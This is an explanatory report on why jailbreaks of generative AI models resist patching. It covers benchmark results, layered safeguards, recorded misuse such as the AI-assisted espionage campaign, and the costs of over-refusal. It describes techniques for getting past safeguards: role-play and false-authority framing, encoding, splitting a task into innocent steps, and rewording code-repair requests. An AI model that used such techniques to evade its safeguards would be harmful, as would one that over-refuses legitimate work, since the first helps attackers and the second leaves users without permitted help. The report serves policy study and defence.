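# Governance concerns raised by jailbreak vulnerabilities in generative AI systems

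## What is a jailbreak, and why can it not be patched like a software bug?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a generative AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces behaviour they are meant to prevent. Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or other material in response to a prompt, the request that a user types in ordinary language. The best-known systems are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of these models now also work as agents that can run code, browse websites and handle files on a user's behalf. The knowledge that lets a model explain a disease or repair a program can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Developers therefore add safeguards to stop or detect misuse.

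People began to share jailbreaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and no developer has found a way to rule them out. The models have also become far more capable. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its new model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

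### The layers around a model

Protection starts in training, when the developer takes a model that can already produce language and trains it further, often on human ratings of its answers, to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests. Developers also attack the model and train it to withstand the attacks they find. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Its refusals come from the same learned parameters as everything else it does, not from a list of forbidden topics.

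That tendency sometimes fails, so developers surround the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic relies on them heavily for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model answers instead. OpenAI has added classifiers that read a model's internal signals while it generates an answer. These can interrupt a harmful response midway, as Kumari reports in *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026.

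Account and access rules add another layer of protection. OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, and it planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a few partners who use it for defence. Developers also review past use for patterns of abuse and can cut off the accounts responsible.

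None of these layers is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, rates content filters as very effective against misuse but still vulnerable to some attacks, and finds that monitors miss some kinds of abuse. Developers therefore combine the layers, an approach called defence in depth. A classifier may catch a prompt that gets past the refusal training, and an attacker whose prompt gets past both may still lose their account.

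### What counts as a jailbreak

Published definitions of a jailbreak differ little. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an engineering consortium, defines it as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards and obtain output the system would normally refuse to give. An attacker may wrap a request in role-play, disguise it with coded language or translation, split it into innocent-looking steps, or approach it gradually over a long conversation.

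The word "jailbreak" is also used for other problems that need different remedies, most often prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads so that it acts against the interests of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One CV contains hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. This harms the recruiter, but the model's answer is not dangerous in itself and safety training does not block it. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user and is trying to get past the developer's safety training. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a classification of injection attacks, note that the two categories overlap but neither contains the other.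 Hidden text that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection. A trick question to a model with no operator instructions to override is only a jailbreak. Hidden text in a web page that got an agent to write malware would be both.

A model may also produce harmful material without a jailbreak, because nothing stops it. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked Dolly, an early open model, forbidden questions without any jailbreak and succeeded about 86% of the time. These were not jailbreaks, because Dolly had barely any safeguards to bypass. Maple and colleagues build this distinction into their test by giving a model each harmful request twice, first plainly and then in a jailbreak's wording. They measure how far the safeguards gave way by the drop in the share of safe answers.

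Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so they can retrain it until it no longer refuses. Retraining removes the safeguard from the model, whereas a jailbreak works through the prompt alone and leaves the model unchanged. Maple and colleagues exclude such changes to the model from their test. A downloaded copy also runs without the developer's own classifiers, account rules or monitoring, so there may be few safeguards left to bypass.

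Some misuse doesn't require a jailbreak, because many skills are dual use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In a follow-up post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists cybersecurity tasks that it often expects to allow, including scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. A criminal who gets help with one of these tasks has misused the model without bypassing its safeguards.

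### A hard case: repairing faulty code

Harmless and harmful requests are hard to tell apart when they call for the same work. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government's response took the model offline for more than two weeks. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software flaws whom Anthropic had asked to review the report, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code containing some publicly known flaws and some planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code's security but repaired the code when asked. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

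Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. A reasonable reply, which *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports alongside her view, is that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates how a flaw could be exploited. Anthropic took a position between these, arguing that the method had reached only into the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block so as to miss fewer harmful ones. It acknowledged that the model had once produced exploit code, but said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

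Whether this was a jailbreak depends on the output in question. A patch for an already identified flaw does not qualify, because Anthropic lists that work as benign and blocking it would have been a false alarm. The search for flaws does qualify, though only as a minor case, because rewording the request produced work that the classifier was set to stop. The exploit code fits the definition best, since Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. But Anthropic published this detailed list only after the dispute. A jailbreak makes a model do something its developer meant to prevent, and outsiders may have no way to know what that was.

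Sorting requests by topic would not settle such cases either. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that topic-based refusal is too crude for cybersecurity, where the same assistance supports both defence and misuse. It proposes judging each request on several aspects of what it offers defenders and attackers.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

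Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they make possible, and much of the difference depends on breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic typically treats even harmful narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity. Serious attacks tend to involve several different tasks, so an attacker whose technique unlocks only one must manage the rest by other means.

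How many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal is a matter of convention. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biological or cyber threats. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models and none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Failing to find a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that a model has none, since a search using different techniques may find one.

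### Why a fix is only partial

Some classic software flaws can be fixed completely. David C gives the example of SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which a visitor to a website enters database commands where the site expects ordinary data. Programmers learned to pass the visitor's text to the database separately from the commands, so the database cannot run that text as an instruction. The attack is now rare on websites.

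A language model has no obvious place to apply such a fix. It takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request and any attached document as one sequence of text and predicts what should follow. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Jailbreaks raise a closely related difficulty, because a refusal is itself a learned response and no set of training examples covers every way of phrasing a request. Outputs also vary from one attempt to the next, as Kumari notes, so a prompt that fails once may work on a retry.

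No tester could try every possible wording. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, allows 100,000<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>250</sup>, sequences of just fifty tokens. Almost all of these would be useless to an attacker. Damianakis and Psounis argue that successful injections follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies. If that is also true of jailbreaks, defenders can learn from those strategies, but they still have to recognise each one in wordings they have never seen.

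The early history of jailbreaks shows why they are hard to patch. From December 2022, users shared jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord chat servers and websites that collect prompts. Over the following year, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from such sources and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. Most of those accounts posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. In November 2023, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that stopped many of the jailbreaks, with about 71% succeeding less than a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues then reworded the most effective ones. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 48% to 52%, changing 5% raised it to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. These figures do not carry over to current models, but they suggest that the safeguard recognised familiar wordings better than the underlying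 requests.

Recent repairs work better but still do not block every attempt. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not cover every possible variant of the technique, and the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than its predecessor did. Moussouris had written that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about the fix, at least for the reported technique, but right that it would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks to check that its safeguards still cover them, which is sensible but does not guarantee protection against new ones.

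Safeguards are still worth having. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that human experts and attack algorithms can consistently get past the safeguards of the most advanced systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes.

### Why this is a matter for governance

If no one can close a weakness for good, someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and no single party can decide for everyone. A developer controls only its own safeguards, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* points out that an attacker refused by one model can move to another. A developer also can't repair every copy of an open-weight model that is already on other people's computers. Strict safeguards wrongly refuse some users' requests, but businesses that connect agents to their records may be harmed if safeguards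 fail. Researchers find weaknesses that developers need to know about, but publishing the details can also help attackers. Governments are responsible for public safety, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and how well the safeguards work. When the US government acted on the report about Fable 5, its order led Anthropic to cut off the model for everyone, including people using it to fix flaws.

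## How often do safeguards fail, and what harm has followed?

How often safeguards fail depends on the attacker's skill, the number of attempts, and whether the test covers the model alone or also the classifiers and other layers around it. The same model can therefore look nearly unbreakable in one test and weak in another. There is much less evidence of real harm than of failures in tests, and some of the best-known cases of misuse did not need a jailbreak.

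### Cheap attacks on leading models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's July 2026 test, which ran the same attacks against four leading models. The team built the attacks from 67 building blocks, such as a role-play framing, a false claim of authority or a way of encoding text. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and the team usually adapted them because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to test, so FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations against each model. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

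Each attack was first tested on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, it was tested on 24 new ones. If it passed that stage too, it was tested on the full set of 72 and counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them. Vague or hedged answers did not count as successes. The totals and costs below also appear in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*.

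| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random attacks. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively, since both kinds of attack did well in the same domains. An attacker interested in only one subject might pay even less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in the cyber domain.

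Newer versions are not always safer. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no universal jailbreak in either.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The counts are probably too low, because the team's automated graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a check against 600 human-labelled answers, and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. These errors are far too small to explain the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

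### What a count of zero leaves open

FAR.AI first screened the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a medium reasoning level, which limits how much a model thinks before it answers. It ran Grok and Gemini at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference should have put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage.

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still succeed, at the 95% confidence level. Out of 100 million combinations, that would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. FAR.AI therefore gives a minimum cost for these two models and says that its result is not a certificate of safety.

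A more serious limit is that every attack was static, meaning that the tester did not change the wording in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which do adjust to the target, because they cost too much to run on this scale. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Researchers at Anthropic ran an adaptive attack against the company's own classifiers and report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that between 92% and 100% of their harmful biology requests got past the classifiers on three Claude models older than Fable 5. That test used only 25 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain the result.

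FAR.AI's result of zero therefore rules out an easy break with known techniques. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the same test, and FAR.AI treats resistance to such attacks as a minimum standard for developers. An attacker who can study the model's replies and try again might still succeed. AI Frontiers reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that this is a practical concern.

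### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike FAR.AI's scripts, these specialists can change their approach after every refusal. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI reported that they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

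Jailbreaking was becoming harder, though. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the newer one. The time required rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

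Not every model or subject improved as much. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of AISI's red team said that some developers' latest models took around half an hour to break and others around five hours. Safeguards against some types of request took about ten minutes to break, because companies had concentrated their effort on a few kinds of misuse. A model with strong safeguards against requests about biological weapons may still produce abusive text with little effort from the user.

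The most recent figure, from May 2026, is about six hours. That is how long AISI's red team took to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The model was probably GPT-5.5, which was still OpenAI's latest public model at the end of June. If so, a small group of specialists had already jailbroken the model that resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks.

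A safeguard that takes six hours of skilled work to break may stop an impulsive amateur, but an intelligence service or an organised criminal group could easily spare that time. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it until the developer notices. AISI's times are for people who attack models professionally, so less practised attackers would probably need longer.

### The model alone and the model with its layers

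Much of a commercial model's resistance to jailbreaks can come from safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how its models responded to a fixed set of jailbreak prompts when OpenAI tested them without the classifiers that protect them in public use. GPT-5.6 Sol safely refused only 5.8% of the prompts on high-risk biology and 59% of those on cybersecurity. Astra, released in September 2026, refused 97.3% and 91.5%, respectively.

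These figures overstate the weakness of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary use, because OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. But Astra's improvement seems to reflect more than familiarity with the test, because half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

The low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with FAR.AI's finding because FAR.AI used different prompts and attacked the model through OpenAI's commercial interface, where classifiers could block what the model itself failed to refuse. The contrast suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on those classifiers. An attacker who bypassed them would have found the model fairly compliant.

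A high refusal rate can also be misleading when an attacker gets many attempts. If a model resists 91.5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that it resists twenty in a row is 0.915<sup>20</sup>, or about 17%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused one prompt is likely to refuse a similar one. The developer may also close the account before the twentieth attempt. But the calculation shows why a persistent attacker cares less about the model's average result than its worst. In a second test, OpenAI let its attackers adapt over several turns and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

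OpenAI then tested Astra together with its safeguards. Jailbreaks from earlier testing did not produce working exploits, and neither did systematic variations on them. A search for new techniques found further jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against these. The search took a lot of computing power, with one part of the automated testing using the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. The testers also had an advantage over outsiders because they could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies.

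Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for Astra, which required an attack to unlock work that OpenAI prohibits and leave the model capable of doing it. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the companies and set the criteria, and it says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

Models with safeguards also answer some undisguised dangerous requests. SecureBio, which evaluated Astra's biological safeguards for OpenAI, sent the model requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 17% does not measure how many answers were dangerous, because the answers that safeguards miss can differ greatly in risk, as SecureBio noted in its earlier test.

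Independent tests of the newest models mostly measure weaknesses other than jailbreaks. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 tests of how models behave as agents. The news site iAfrica reports that in the prompt injection tests, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of how well the models resist jailbreaks. But Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is consistent with the findings of AISI's specialists.

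### Open-weight models and the resilience gap

An open-weight model may have no protection beyond the refusals it learned in training. Maple and colleagues tested eight such models for MLCommons in October 2026. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards ranging from violent crime to defamation. They compared the models' responses to the plain requests with their responses to versions reworded using eleven known jailbreak techniques, each limited to one text message with no follow-up.

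The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues call the drop in the share of safe answers the "resilience gap":

(100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points.

The jailbreaks raised the number of unsafe answers by about two thirds. The largest increases were for violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. The models rarely gave unsafe answers about weapons or child sexual exploitation when asked directly, but they did so more often when jailbreaks were used.

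The gap differed sharply between smaller and larger models. The three smaller ones, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally towards the overall average of 7.57, the five larger ones must have had a mean gap of around zero. Three of those five had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. For example, a model that responded safely to 90% of plain requests and 94% of jailbreaks would have a gap of −4 points.

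Strong safeguards are only one possible cause of a negative gap. The model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a typical jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. It may have failed to understand a heavily disguised request and given a useless answer, which counts as safe. The graders may also have made errors. Maple and colleagues found that the AI models they used as judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. The gap alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart. It should be read alongside the plain failure rate and a measure of the model's capability, because a model that never gives a useful answer would be scored as perfectly safe.

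An increase of 7.57 points may seem modest beside FAR.AI's hundreds of universal jailbreaks because Maple and colleagues averaged over all the techniques, effective or not, while FAR.AI looked for ones that worked almost every time, as attackers do. The average is useful for comparing models, but it understates what a determined person could get out of the weaker ones.

### Misuse on record

A dangerous answer in a test shows that a safeguard failed, but not that anyone was harmed. Judging whether a jailbreak caused harm requires knowing what the attacker did with the answer and what they could have done without it. Public accounts of misuse often omit one or both.

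The clearest case is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and called the first to be orchestrated by AI. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its AI model, Claude, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers bypassed a safeguard by splitting the operation into tasks that looked innocent and claiming to be a security firm doing defensive tests.

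Claude's contribution is harder to judge. The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can obtain, and a state-backed team could presumably have used them without AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the work, so the main benefit was probably speed and the ability to attack many targets with few people. Claude also overstated its findings at times, so the attackers had to check them.

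Extremist and other violent uses are less clearly linked to jailbreaks. In January 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, in which he died and several bystanders had minor injuries. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. If so, he did not need a jailbreak and might have found much the same information with a search engine.

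Timm and colleagues also cite a 2026 report on the terrorist group Boko Haram, which has used AI models in combat and in its daily operations. This use does not by itself imply a jailbreak, because such a group can get help with tasks like translation or administration without asking for anything a safeguard is meant to stop. They also cite a Florida lawsuit claiming that OpenAI let ChatGPT assist mass shooters. The shootings are established harm, but ChatGPT's role in them is an allegation.

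The record for ordinary hacking is no clearer. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an "AI-powered hack" after which some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services were down for days. Engadget does not identify the model or say whether the attackers bypassed a safeguard. They might have used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, or asked a commercial model for help it was allowed to give.

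These cases show only that jailbreaks have contributed to at least one serious intrusion, and that criminals and extremists use AI in ways that may or may not involve jailbreaks. The public record is almost certainly incomplete. A developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, and a successful jailbreak may look like normal use. Nobody monitors most downloaded copies of open-weight models.

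### Harm that tests only suggest

Timm and colleagues list shootings, bombings, terrorist operations and cyberattacks, but no chemical or biological attacks, which are among the worst outcomes safeguards are meant to prevent. Concern about those attacks, and about much larger cyberattacks, is based on what models can do in tests.

The strongest recent evidence is from cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off and no human guidance, took control of the network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

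This gives a rough idea of what a criminal might gain from a complete jailbreak of Astra if they could keep it working for fifteen hours without losing the account. A given failure rate is also riskier now than it was in the summer, when FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because a jailbreak of that model would not have given an attacker this ability.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve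 the models' performance.

For chemical and biological weapons, more steps separate a jailbroken answer from harm. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but did not directly test whether they were accurate. AISI warns that a model's compliance may be a poor indicator of risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so bypassing one refusal would not be enough. That is plausible, but less reassuring when the jailbreak is universal and the attacker can keep asking.

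Developers also cannot count on a jailbreak making a strong model much less competent. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of the small Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but that of the stronger Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. How much a competent jailbroken model would help a particular attacker is still largely unmeasured. FAR.AI did not assess this, and AISI's network test did not include a human attacker.

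## What should developers do to limit jailbreaks, and what does it cost users?

Developers cannot rule out jailbreaks, so they try to make them slow and expensive to find, and to catch misuse before it spreads. Anthropic stated this goal when it launched Fable 5. The usual measures are several layers of safeguards, testing before release, quick repairs, monitoring, and fuller access for vetted users. These measures also affect people who don't intend to misuse a model. A classifier may block a harmless question, and a developer may store private conversations or ask users to prove who they are.

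### Layers that fail in different ways

An extra layer of defense helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss. Suppose a model's refusal training and its classifier each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if the same disguises fool both, the figure could stay close to one in ten.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the weaknesses of each layer of defence. Safety training changes a model's behaviour but doesn't remove its knowledge, which a jailbreak may still bring out. Classifiers built from language models can assess what a request means, but they add cost and delay. An attacker may also evade them by spreading a task across several accounts.

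A linear probe is a much simpler classifier. It checks the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, for patterns that tend to accompany harmful output. Probes take little compute and can sometimes catch a harmful answer whose wording looks innocent. But they generally have to be retrained for each new version of a model, and they may miss cases unlike their training examples.

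Timm and colleagues recommend using probes alongside independent filters on requests and answers, with filters that cover the whole conversation and recognise common ways of encoding text. They also advise developers to monitor the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which may reveal a harmful plan even when the answer is encoded. They want developers to train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, so that nobody can turn off a safeguard by giving the model a new role.

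### Testing and repair

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends testing each layer separately to locate weaknesses, then testing the whole system as the public will use it, because layers that work well alone can fail in combination. Testers need to know both how to jailbreak a model and how real cyberattacks work, because some disguised requests depend on technical knowledge.

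Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic judged the remaining risk acceptable and released Fable 5. It has since offered to let the US government test its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

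After release, a developer needs to act quickly on new reports. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But quick repairs can make a model less useful. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "over-refusal", in which an overly cautious model declines legitimate requests such as medical questions. The classifier that Anthropic retrained after the Amazon report caused over-refusal of routine coding requests.

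### Four categories of cyber request

In July 2026, Anthropic published the rule that determines what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block. The rule divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would struggle to find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
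| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how a piece of malware works | Allow, although the safety margin catches some requests by mistake |

Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, but this also affects some legitimate users. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection software, but Anthropic prohibits help with this because evasion is common in real attacks and can do great harm.

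High-risk dual use is harder to judge. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points, and a criminal may take the same steps. They differ in who is doing the work and whether the network's owner has agreed to it, and a prompt cannot prove either.

Searching for software flaws can fall into either dual-use category, depending on how hard the flaw is to find, which nobody knows until someone has found it. The same request to check a program for weaknesses could turn up a trivial mistake or a dangerous flaw, so a classifier cannot reliably categorize the request from its text alone. The line between the categories also shifts as other models improve, because a flaw that they can find no longer counts as high-risk.

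Anthropic relaxed the rule itself about two months later. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new version may search for software flaws but not develop exploits for them. Requests for exploits, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs still go to the company's less capable Opus models. Anthropic had evidently decided that the original rule blocked too much useful work by defenders.

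### Why a wider margin blocks so many harmless requests

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. It accepted more blocks on harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones.

How much this burdens users depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In an example with invented numbers, a developer receives one million cybersecurity requests, 100 from attackers and 999,900 harmless. It can choose between two settings for its classifier.

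| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks blocked | 90% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Attacks blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 49,995 |

The wide margin stops nine more attacks and blocks 39,996 more harmless requests:

39,996 / 9 = 4,444 harmless requests blocked for each extra attack stopped.

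Only about one in 500 of the blocked requests is now an attack. The classifier blocks 99% of attacks and only 5% of harmless requests, but harmless requests are so much more common that they make up nearly all of what it blocks. If one request in ten were an attack, the same change of setting would block only four more harmless requests for each extra attack it stopped.

Whether 4,444 is too many depends on what the attack could do and what a blocked user loses. That number might be acceptable for preventing a major attack on a power grid, but too high for stopping someone from getting a simple script they could find elsewhere.

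At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If attacks are much rarer than that, nearly all of the flagged sessions were harmless. The rate also differs widely between users. A novelist might never trigger the safeguards, while a security engineer might trigger them several times a day.

A more accurate classifier can reduce both kinds of error, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. With Fable 5.1, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. That drop reflects both greater accuracy and a rule change that allowed searches for flaws.

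### Defenders, scientists and ordinary users

The wide margin affected security researchers as soon as Fable 5 came out. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic's list classes secure coding as benign, so the classifiers were blocking work the company did not want to block.

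Anthropic replies that a blocked user still gets help from the fallback model, initially Opus 4.8. For many tasks this is much better than a refusal, but it is less useful to a defender who wants the strongest model because weaker ones have already failed to solve the problem.

Scientists faced tighter limits because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. The company's tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and legitimate research can look very similar to weapons work. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

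In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and reduced the number of diverted requests by about 85%. This mostly helped people asking everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses doing clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

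Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. On that view, the broad block gave most people early access but shut out biologists, who would have had to wait either way. This is a fair defence of a temporary measure, though it weakens the longer researchers have to wait.

Caution is also easier to justify in biology than in most cybersecurity work, because a company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Still, the 85% reduction suggests that most of the original blocks added little protection. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how many additional dangerous requests now get through.

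### Wider access for vetted users

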